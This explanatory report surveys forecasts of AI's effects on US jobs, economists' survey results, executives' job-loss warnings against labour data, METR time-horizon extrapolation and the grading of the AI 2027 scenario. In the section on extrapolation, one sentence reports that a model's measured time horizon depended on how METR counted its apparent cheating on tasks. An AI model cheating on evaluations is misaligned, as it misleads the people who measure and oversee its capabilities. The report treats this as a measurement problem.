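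Metaculus has the largest set of questions on the subject, with 93 in its *Labor Automation Tournament*. They cover topics such as the change in the number of US software developers by 2030 and 2035 and the unemployment rate among new graduates in 2027. The median forecast on Metaculus is a 1% rise in total employment by 2027 and a 0.5% fall by 2030. One forecaster explained that they lowered the existing trend only slightly to get their 2027 figure, because firms adopt AI slowly. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Metaculus' chief executive discusses how far the site's forecasts diverge from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections (Frazier and Turan, 2026).

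Metaculus also tries to isolate AI's effect on jobs. According to *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, it asks forecasters in some questions what would happen to jobs if AI made no further progress. Subtracting those forecasts from the ordinary ones gives an estimate of AI's effect, which unemployment contracts can't provide. But AI has kept progressing, so nobody can ever score the forecasts for a world in which it stopped. Participation is also thin, with 27 active forecasters on a typical hub question in early December 2026, according to Metaculus.

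LEAP, the expert panel, forecast hiring instead of employment. In late 2025, experts and superforecasters predicted what share of new hires at the 15 top technology companies would have at most one year's experience. That share was 15% in both 2019 and 2023 but had since fallen to 7%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected it to stay close to 7% through 2040, while the median superforecaster expected it to be 10% by then.

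Hiring should react to AI sooner than total employment does, but the junior share of hires doesn't measure how many juniors are hired. A company that hires 70 juniors among 1,000 people one year and 35 among 500 the next has halved its junior hiring, yet the share is still 7%. The panel also disagreed about the cause. Some forecasters expected firms to combine AI with outsourcing and favour mid-level staff, while others pointed to the wider economy. An accurate forecast of 7% therefore wouldn't show that AI was responsible.

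Studies that compare workers exposed to AI with similar but less exposed workers are better at separating AI's effect from other causes, because a recession or a change in interest rates should affect both groups. A contract could copy this design by paying based on the difference in employment growth between two occupations, such as software development and civil engineering. Traders would still have to consider other causes that affect only one of the occupations.

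### What economists expect

The most detailed survey is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a March 2026 paper led by Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and Otto Kuusela of the Forecasting Research Institute. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours and offered prizes for the best written reasoning, but none for accuracy. About 3% of the experts invited finished it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region.

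The survey used LEAP's three scenarios for AI in 2030, which describe what AI can do, not how widely it is used. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost any freelance software job that takes an experienced person up to five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can. In the rapid one, it outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer-service worker, and robots can do housework in any home.

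On average, economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. These are probabilities that a panel in 2030 would pick each scenario most often, whereas LEAP's original question was about shares of a vote. However, respondents were also shown LEAP's earlier averages of 30%, 48% and 22%, which may have pulled their answers towards those figures.

The main employment measure was the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% at the start of 2025. Economists' median forecast for 2050 was 58.3% overall and 55.0% if AI progress is rapid. The paper attributes roughly half of the fall in the rapid case to AI. From a rate of 62% in February 2026, participation would fall by 7 points in the rapid case. It would fall by only 2.8 points in the slow case, mainly because the population is ageing. The difference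 of 4.2 points is 60% of the fall in the rapid case, or about 11 million people in a population of 270 million. The paper rounds these figures down to half and 10 million.

That subtraction assumes that AI has almost no effect on participation in the slow scenario, and that the two scenarios otherwise lead to similar economies. If slow progress also drives some people out of work, the subtraction understates AI's effect. The economists' 80% range for participation in 2050 in the rapid scenario is also wide, from 45.5% to 61%, and its upper end is close to today's rate.

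Economists' forecasts for 2030 suggest that a contract on the unemployment rate could miss most of AI's effect on jobs. Their median forecasts were 5% unemployment and 61.5% labour force participation if AI progress is slow, and 6% unemployment and about 59% participation if it is rapid. These medians imply that the share of adults with a job would be almost three points lower in the rapid case, or more than 7 million people. Nearly four fifths of that difference comes from people leaving the labour force rather than from higher unemployment. This calculation is rough because the medians come from separate questions, but it suggests that participation would be a better subject for a market on AI and jobs.

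Economists were also unsure which jobs would suffer. The paper found no relationship between their forecasts of which occupations would grow by 2030 and a standard measure of how many tasks in each occupation language models can speed up. The economists expected clerks and machine operators to lose jobs, and carers and health professionals to gain them. A contract on an occupation that researchers class as exposed may therefore measure a change that many economists don't expect.

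### Do economists disagree about AI or about the economy?

The survey's results suggest that economists disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they expect different effects from the same level of AI. The economist Tom Cunningham argued the opposite in 2025, that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. The table shows the researchers' breakdown of how much of the total variance in economists' forecasts comes from each person's own uncertainty, from differences in what people expect at a given level of AI, and from differences in how likely they think rapid progress is.

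| Source of the spread | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 | Unemployment, 2030 | Unemployment, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's own uncertainty | 88% | 60% | 84% | 75% |
| Different expectations at a given level of AI | 12% | 40% | 15% | 25% |
| Different views on how likely rapid progress is | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The last row is tiny partly because the researchers merged the slow and moderate scenarios. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, the effect on their job forecasts appears in the middle row. That row also includes disagreements unrelated to AI, such as how much ageing will reduce participation by 2050. In addition, few of the economists thought rapid progress likely, and half gave it a probability between 7% and 20%. A sample with more people who were sure of it would have produced a larger figure in the last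 row.

Other results in the paper still support its conclusion. Economists who thought rapid progress more likely expected slightly lower participation than the other economists did, but the forecasts overlapped heavily. In February 2026, LEAP's respondents thought rapid progress more likely than the survey's respondents had, but the two groups' economic forecasts were much the same.

News about AI capabilities should therefore change a jobs forecast only modestly. If we treat the economists' medians as averages, raising their chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50% would lower the expected labor force participation rate for 2030 from 61.0% to about 60.2%. That drop is a fifth of the standard deviation of their forecasts, which was 4 points. The correct adjustment could be much larger if economists are wrong about how much capable AI would affect employment.

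### Which forecasts can be checked by the end of 2027?

Most of the survey's forecasts and many of the Metaculus questions are for 2030 and 2050. A Kalshi contract on US labour productivity growing by more than 2% a year, which had 60% odds, runs until 2031, according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi Gives 60% Odds to U.S. Productivity Growth Above 2% a Year* (2026). The table lists the forecasts whose outcomes are known or will be by about the end of 2027.

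| Forecast | What forecasters expected | When the answer is due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold: software engineers' unemployment above 6% by September 2025 | 26% chance in July 2025 | Autumn 2025 | 3.9% in the closest official series |
| Kalshi: unemployment above 5% during 2026 | 51% in March, 27% in June | January 2027 | Very unlikely |
| Federal Reserve committee: unemployment in late 2026 | 4.3% to 4.4% | January 2027 | 4.0% in November |
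| Kalshi: more tech layoffs in 2026 than in 2025 | 70% in March | Early 2027 | Open |
| LEAP: junior share of hires at top tech companies in 2026 | About 7% | 2027 | Open |
| Metaculus: change in total US employment by 2027 | Up 1% | Late 2027 or early 2028 | Open |

Monthly contracts settle much faster. Kalshi's contract on January's unemployment rate paid out five minutes after it closed, and Robinhood's *Unemployment in November* contract was due to settle on December 4.

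If unemployment stays below 5% in December, Kalshi's March price will have a squared error of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast, and its June price will have an error of 0.07. That would mean traders overestimated the risk in March, but one result can't show whether they were too worried about AI or about the economy. An older forecast looks worse. In November 2024, the 14 people who had answered Metaculus' *What will be the annual US unemployment rate in 2027* (2022) had a median forecast of 6.2%, more than two points above the latest monthly rate, although the middle range of their forecasts extended down to 4.2%. The official 2027 rate is due in January 2028.

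The economists' survey also included a few short-range questions. Respondents forecast unemployment and inflation for March 2026, and the government published the actual figures after the paper came out. They also forecast economic growth and productivity for late 2026, and the annual revenue of the largest AI company at the end of December. Those figures will be available in early 2027. Researchers could then check whether the respondents who were most accurate about AI revenue and productivity also expected larger job losses by 2030. Their accuracy would be a reason to give their long-range forecasts more weight.

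## How do executives' warnings of job losses compare with employment data?

Some AI company leaders expect far larger and earlier job losses than most economists do. So far, US data show weaker employment among young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, but nothing close to the unemployment that the boldest warnings describe.

### What the leaders said

The best-known warning is Amodei's. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) paraphrased him as saying in a May 2025 interview that AI "could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Axios also quoted him directly, imagining an economy that grows at 10% a year while "20% of people don't have jobs". Neither statement includes a probability.

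Later accounts changed the warning slightly. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO makes shocking admission about AI* gives the timeframe as "within five years", which drops the one-year end of the range. It also quotes Amodei telling Fox News that entry-level jobs "will be replaced by AI systems", a firmer claim than the original "could".

Amodei's own position has also changed, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In May 2026 Amodei argued that if AI automates 90% of a job, people will do the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. In June he said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

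The table lists his 2025 warning alongside statements by other leaders. Jensen Huang runs the chipmaker Nvidia, Emad Mostaque used to run the AI company Stability AI, and Peter McCrory is Anthropic's head of economics.

| Speaker and date | Statement | What it concerns | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | Meta and others will "probably" have an AI that works as "a sort of mid-level engineer" | Capability | End of 2025 |
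| Huang, May 2025 | "You're not going to lose your job to an AI", but to a person who uses one | Jobs | None |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go | Jobs | May 2026 to May 2030 |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Unemployment could reach 10–20% | Unemployment rate | May 2026 to May 2030 |
| Altman, July 2025 | Some jobs, such as customer support, will be "totally, totally gone" | Jobs | None |
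| Mostaque, 2025 | AI will probably do any screen-based job "better, faster, and cheaper" | Capability | End of 2026 |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | Most tasks of lawyers, accountants and other office workers will be "fully automated" in 12 to 18 months | Tasks | August 2027 |
| McCrory, July 2026 | AI won't make unemployment "noticeably higher a year from now" | Unemployment rate | July 2027 |

Suleyman's forecast could come true without anyone losing a job. If AI took over most of an accountant's tasks, a firm might employ fewer accountants, or it might keep them all and sell more advice. Axios treated a claim about tasks as a claim about jobs when it cited Zuckerberg's remark as a prediction that mid-level programmers would soon be unnecessary. He had said only that the AI he described would eventually reduce the need for people to do the work.

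### The radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, reasoned the same way in 2016. "People should stop training radiologists now," he told a conference in Toronto. He said it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

US hospitals wanted more radiologists. Residency programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025, and average pay had risen 48% in a decade to $520,000, according to Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025). Hinton told The New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, though he still thought he was right about the direction.

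Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI did all of that work, each radiologist could handle about 56% more patients. Hospitals would then need 36% fewer radiologists if the number of patients stayed the same, but as many as they have now if demand for scans grew by 56%.

The precedent is a good reason to distrust any forecast that counts automated tasks as lost jobs. It is less reassuring for office workers such as junior marketers, because their work has no equivalent to the general requirement that a qualified doctor take responsibility for a hospital diagnosis.

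### Unemployment and payrolls

The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from a revised 4.5% a year earlier. But according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026), the rate fell in November partly because the labour force shrank by about 178,000. It has shrunk by 1 million over the past year.

Those departures are too few to hide the crisis that Amodei described. If all 1 million people were still looking for work, the unemployment rate would be about 4.6%. Many of them probably left for reasons unrelated to AI, such as retirement.

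Employers also cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. This figure provides almost no evidence about AI. A monthly change has to be about 122,000 to be statistically significant, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Even the gap between the forecast and the result is smaller than that. The monthly figures for 2026 have ranged from a loss of 156,000 in February to a gain of 214,000 in March, according to Brown's *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

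The totals also combine jobs that AI removes with jobs that it creates. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports an estimate by Goldman Sachs economists that construction work linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022. Those jobs could offset many office job losses, at least until the construction is finished. In June the bank estimated AI's net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects, or 132,000 a year. A loss of that size would be too small to see in the monthly payroll figures.

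### Young workers in exposed occupations

Payroll records give the strongest evidence that a particular group of workers is losing out. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. It ranks occupations by how much language models could affect their tasks, divides them into fifths, and compares 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed fifths with people of the same age in the other three.

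Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the exposed group and grew by about 10% in the comparison group. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the comparison group (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Almost half of that gap comes from growth in the comparison group, not from job losses in the exposed group.

Older workers in the exposed occupations had no comparable gap, which makes a general slump in those occupations a less likely explanation. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising in those where they mostly use it to assist their work.

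Other causes could still account for some of the gap. Economists at Google attributed the first version of the result to interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Higher rates discourage hiring, and tech firms may be especially sensitive to them. But the gap remained when Brynjolfsson and his co-authors controlled for exposure to rate rises or left out tech firms. It also grew from 15% to 19% in the year to June 2026, long after rates had peaked.

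Education is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the gap shrinks after adjusting for how educated the workers in each occupation are. Graduates could be struggling for some other reason, or AI could be hurting them because it is good at what universities teach. The exposed and less exposed occupations had also begun to diverge at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic.

The ADP sample isn't typical of the US economy either. It contains few firms with under ten employees and overrepresents workers in exposed occupations. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers acknowledge that the gap is smaller in national surveys. They also found that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. They call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused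 the whole gap or any specific share of it.

However, McCrory found in official data that unemployment had not worsened among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate, compared with workers in less exposed jobs. The two findings are compatible because the gap in the ADP data comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not dismissing them. Official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked doesn't raise any occupation's unemployment rate. McCrory also noted that hiring of young people in exposed jobs had softened.

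Researchers have since found similar effects on young workers in AI-exposed jobs in other US data and in the UK, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy. These effects began in 2022, which weakens the case that AI is responsible, because OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until November 30 of that year. AI probably explains part of the gap that has opened since then, but its share could be well under half.

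### France, Canada and call centres

Evidence from other countries is mixed. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in AI-exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026), but total headcount has not discernibly fallen. As in the US, this compares occupations, so anything else that hit the exposed ones harder, such as a tech downturn, could produce the same pattern.

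Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, Head Topics reported in November. Hiring of young Canadians fell in jobs with little exposure to AI as well as in more exposed jobs, a pattern that a weak economy would explain and AI wouldn't. The comparison could still miss a small AI effect on top of a general decline.

Call centres are a test of Altman's remark about customer support. Revelio Labs, a firm that analyses workforce data, reported in October that global call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, after more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of chatbots. Revelio compared employment over time, without a group of similar workers unaffected by AI, so other kinds of cheaper software or a fall in demand could also be responsible. The Philippine industry association, however,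 told The Straits Times that its contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people employers lay off or dismiss in a typical month.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, keeps a similar count of announced cuts. Its monthly figures vary widely. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026, but for only 1,265 in October. In November the figure rose to 20,992, or 28% of all announced cuts, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

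Procter & Gamble may account for much of that jump. In November, the company said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20–30% by 2030 (Blumenfeld 2026, *Challenger Report*). Consumer goods makers announced 16,807 cuts that month, the most of any industry, and Ohio, where the company is based, led all states with 15,790. If the count includes the whole plan, many of November's AI layoffs are years away and some may never happen.

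AI's share of announced job cuts rose from about 5% in the first eleven months of 2025 to 21% in the same months of 2026. Part of the rise is due to a fall in other layoffs. Total announced cuts fell by 41%, largely because government cuts, which had raised the 2025 total, fell by 92%.

Employers may blame AI for layoffs even if it didn't take over the work of the people who left. Companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's role, and those that sell AI have another, because their own layoffs can advertise their products. A company may also lay people off to pay for AI that can't yet replace them. Lichtenberg reports that Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray & Christmas said in April that the money for these roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was taking over the work. An employer's explanation is more convincing if it identifies the work that AI will change. Human Resources Director's *AI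 blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) attributes this test to Challenger's firm and the data company Lightcast.

The counts also miss jobs that disappear when firms stop replacing people who leave, because those firms have nothing to announce. The ADP data suggest that most of the adjustment happens this way.

Recessions could make AI's role in layoffs even harder to see. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that Goldman's Joseph Briggs found companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns. In a downturn, firms would probably blame the economy for cuts that AI had made possible. If Briggs is right, a low count of AI layoffs in 2026 is weaker evidence against Amodei's warning than it appears.

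Executives have less reason to impress investors when they answer confidential surveys than when they speak publicly. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. More than 80% of firms reported no effect from AI on their employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to reduce their firms' employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Executives may not notice small effects, and a survey of existing firms leaves out any that AI has put out of business, but a 0.7% reduction is far smaller than the loss of half the jobs in any large category.

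Comparisons between industries suggest that AI has some effect on jobs. Goldman found that industries that use AI more tend to have weaker payroll growth and higher unemployment. According to *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026), the bank still described the effects in August as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". Tech companies are among the heaviest users of AI, but they also overhired during the pandemic, so the correlation overstates AI's effect if they would have shrunk anyway.

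### What losing half of entry-level jobs would require

Amodei didn't define "entry-level", and the term has no official statistical definition. A workable one is the group that Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed, people aged 22 to 25 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. It is imperfect because it includes some people who have already been promoted and leaves out career changers who start again at 40. For illustration, suppose the US has a round 5 million such jobs.

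| Path | Fall per year | Jobs lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Half gone in one year | 50% | 2.5 million |
| Half gone in five years | 13% | 500,000 on average |
| Observed fall relative to peers, July 2025 to June 2026 | 5% | 250,000 |
| Observed fall in actual employment, November 2022 to June 2026 | 3% | 150,000 |

The third row is the most favorable to Amodei's warning, because it covers roughly the first year after he gave it and attributes the whole relative decline to AI. At that pace, about 23% of the jobs would be gone by May 2030, less than half the share he said could disappear. To reach 50% by then, the decline would have to speed up from 5% a year to about 15% a year from June 2026 onwards.

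A decline that fast could happen without layoffs. Everyone who is 22 to 25 today will have left the age group within four years, so if firms employed half as many people from each new cohort, half of the age group's jobs would be gone by about 2030. Only a quarter of US workplaces used AI in Goldman's latest figures, and another 28% expected to within six months, although even minimal use counts. A faster decline is possible, but firms would have to change their hiring much more than they have so far.

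Under this definition, halving entry-level white-collar jobs also wouldn't be enough to cause the 10% unemployment in Amodei's warning. Losing 2.5 million jobs would raise the unemployment rate from October's 4.1% to about 5.6%, even if everyone affected kept looking for work. A rate of 10% would require about 10 million more unemployed people, so three quarters of them would have to come from outside this group. Entry-level losses could account for all of them only if there were about 20 million entry-level white-collar jobs to halve.

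### Which warnings have failed?

Amodei's warning did not come true within one year, the early end of his range. In May 2026 unemployment was between 4.1% and 4.3%, and young people's employment in exposed occupations had fallen by far less than half. Because he gave a range and said "could", his forecast hasn't failed in the way a firm one-year prediction would have, but anyone who planned for the early end of the range would have been badly wrong.

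Hinton's advice about radiologists was wrong as a forecast of demand for them, even by his ten-year deadline. Mostaque's prediction will almost certainly prove wrong on December 31, because it covers every job done at a screen, and in October OpenAI's agents still couldn't finish most two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

The five-year version of Amodei's warning runs until May 2030. Its prediction about jobs looks unlikely to come true at the current pace, and its prediction about unemployment looks even less likely. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now update their main results every month, so forecasters can check whether the decline is accelerating as the warning requires. If the gap grows from 19% to about 30% by mid-2027, the decline will be close to the required pace, but if it stays near 19%, the warning will be very unlikely to come true.

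Suleyman's prediction runs until August 2027, but he gave no test for "fully automated", and employment figures can't serve as one. McCrory's is easier to check. He will have been right if unemployment is still near 4% next July, but if it is much higher, people will disagree about whether AI was the reason.

The statements by Zuckerberg, Altman and Huang can't be graded as right or wrong. Zuckerberg set a deadline, but people could disagree about whether the coding agents of 2025 worked as "a sort of mid-level engineer". Altman gave no date by which customer support jobs would be gone, so a 5% fall in call centre employment could mean that he was early or that he was wrong. Huang's statement is even harder to prove wrong, because whenever a company replaces ten people with one person and an AI, he can say that the ten lost their jobs to that person.

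## Do trend extrapolation, published scenarios or AI forecasters do better?

Extending the recent trend in time horizons has probably predicted them better than an expert panel did, but the result depends heavily on which years the trend covers. The scenario *AI 2027* expected benchmark scores to rise faster than they did. AI forecasting systems had nearly caught up with professional forecasters by spring 2026, although nobody seems to have scored them solely on questions about AI.

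### Extending METR's trend

The time horizon comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which tested 13 models from 2019 to 2025 on 170 tasks. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to do the work and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve for each model. If *H* is the model's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t* is

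P(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*)

The exponent *b* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Figures posted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, which implies a *b* of about 0.8. GPT-5's chance of success also varied widely between tasks of similar length. METR found that on tasks of roughly two hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

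The best models' horizons have grown roughly exponentially. If the horizon starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *D* months, then after *m* months it is

*H*(*m*) = *H*₀ × 2^(*m*/*D*)

METR's original estimate of the doubling time, *D*, was about seven months, although Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives that estimate as four. The best model in February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of 56 minutes. The published seven-month trend implied three doublings in the 21 months to November 2026, which gives 56 × 8 = 448 minutes, or about 7.5 hours.

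The actual figure was much higher than the seven-month trend predicted. In November, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means 40 hours at 50% success, the trend's prediction was too low by a factor of five. Growing from 56 minutes to 40 hours in 21 months takes 5.4 doublings, or one every 3.9 months. METR estimates that the current doubling time is 3.6 months.

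Forecasters who started later and used a more recent slope could have come closer. The table extends several trends to late November 2026. The GPT-5 row uses a doubling-time estimate from ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and the Opus rows use figures from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

| Starting point | Doubling time | Years the trend covers | Implied horizon |
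|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 56 minutes, February 2025 | 7 months | 2019 to early 2025 | 7.5 hours |
| GPT-5, 2 hours 17 minutes, August 2025 | 135 days | 2025 | 25 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 5 hours 20 minutes, November 2025 | 196.5 days | From 2019 | 19 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 130.8 days | From 2023 | 37 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.6 days | From 2024 | 93 hours |

The last three rows start from the same model and differ only in how much history they include, yet the highest forecast is almost five times the lowest. The trend from 2023 was almost exactly right, but a forecaster in January 2026 could not have known to use it.

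Cotra faced this choice in January, when she forecast 24 hours for the end of 2026. METR's November figure is close to her 80th percentile of 40 hours, so her first forecast was low but not badly wrong. Her revised estimate of more than 100 hours now looks too high, unless a newer model does far better before the year ends.

Extrapolating the trend also seems to have been more accurate than LEAP's experts, whose median forecast for the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. Doubling every 131 days from April's record of 1.5 hours would have given 5.8 hours by December 31. METR's 80% figure for GPT-6 Astra isn't in the news reports, but if the model's curve has the same shape as GPT-5's, a 40-hour horizon at 50% means about 7 hours at 80%.

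### Where extrapolation goes wrong

The longest tasks determine the newest models' scores, and there are few of them. METR's January 2026 update doubled the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but only to 31 out of 228. People had completed five of those 31 under timed conditions, and the other times were estimates. Only five tasks in the set took 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Once a model can do nearly all of the longest tasks, the test can't distinguish a very good model from a better one. METR's November update adds much longer tasks, but their human times are mostly estimates too.

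The small number of tasks also makes the result sensitive to how METR scores each attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol's figure ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR counted apparent cheating, and was 71 hours when METR left those attempts out.

Errors in the human times could inflate the best models' horizons as well. METR (2026) estimated that correcting for them might lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, but couldn't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. Excluding publicly available tasks lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%.

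Errors of this size matter less for forecast dates than for measured time horizons. If a model's 40-hour horizon is really 28 hours, the model is half a doubling behind where it seemed to be, or about two months at the current pace. Even a 60% reduction would delay the forecast by only about five months. An error in the trend's slope matters more because it compounds over time.

The slope of the trend can change when the test changes. When METR switched to the new tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because older models scored lower and newer ones scored higher. Both versions of the test covered broadly the same models.

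Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian instead estimated the relationship from METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models passed through the easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so the trend might have been expected to slow afterwards. It didn't, which suggests that the underlying progress sped up.

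Other forecasts based on extrapolating trends have also been too slow. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates that GPT-6 Astra, which came out in 2026, can do tasks 15 to 40 minutes long without writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that this horizon might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the trend-based forecasts he published in March 2025 for the end of 2026 were also too low.

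These examples all come from a period of acceleration, so they don't show that extrapolation is generally too cautious. Training by trial and error has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It works less well where success is slow to confirm or hard to define. The trend in checkable tasks could therefore continue while other abilities improve at a different rate, and METR's November results suggest this is happening. METR asked models to design tests that its researchers could use, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The best came from Claude Opus 5.5, which METR rated "borderline above the bar". Every model had been clearly below the bar a year earlier, so models are improving, but METR has too few tasks of this kind to calculate how fast.

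One alternative is to extrapolate a broader measure, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and so doesn't depend on any one of them staying hard. There seems to be no published test of forecasts made from it. Converting the index into time horizons is also risky. The conversion that Naam cites gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, nearly four times the rough estimate of 7 hours above. Even when Naam compared the same models, the converted figures were 33 times the horizon for OpenAI's own work and 41 times the horizon for Google's.

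A high index score doesn't guarantee that a model can do a whole job, either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two with the highest index scores.

### AI 2027 against the calendar

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in spring 2025. It describes how AI might develop from 2025 to 2027, ending with a rapid move from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. It gives numbers for specific dates so that people can check it later.

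A scenario with many details will almost certainly get some of them wrong. If it made ten independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being right, all ten would come true only 11% of the time. It is fairer to ask whether events are moving faster or slower than the scenario described. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this for their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They calculated a pace for each quantity, where 100% means on schedule and 50% means half the predicted speed. Overall, they put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July 2026 they raised this to about 75% after more data came in. They also judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule, though it is easier to be generous when grading those.

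The 65% depends on how they combined the results. Averaging by category gave 58 to 66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the category figures, which were less flattering to them.

| Prediction | Date | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | About 75% in August, 80.9% at the end of the year | Too early |
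| 80% time horizon of about 4 hours | End of 2025 | 1.5 hours in April 2026, 3.1 hours in May | Too early |
| All 2025 quantities combined | 2025 | 65% of predicted pace, later revised to about 75% | Too fast |
| AI speeds up AI research by about 1.7 times | Spring 2027 | Perhaps reached at Anthropic by November 2026 | Too late, if METR is right |

Outsiders noticed the first two misses early. In August 2025, readers in tdo's forum thread pointed out that SWE-bench scores were well below what the scenario had predicted, and one reader took the four-hour figure from the scenario's graph of time horizons. Lifland and Kokotajlo later called the slow progress on SWE-bench surprising.

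Naam's outside review is harsher. He calculates that the scenario's time horizons were more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work. The comparison is partly unfair, because the scenario's curve describes clearly specified coding tasks of the kind METR uses. But the scenario depends on AI doing real research, so anyone who used the curve to predict AI's research ability would have been far too optimistic.

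In the last row of the table, by contrast, the speed-up from AI is ahead of the scenario. METR estimated in early November that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. That works out to a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts five months ahead of the scenario. However, METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. By the same arithmetic, that means a speed-up from AI of 1.2 to 2.4 times, and a value near the bottom of that range could erase the lead. Anthropic also had METR redact much of the evidence, and a few weeks earlier Google had reported no significant acceleration in its own research.

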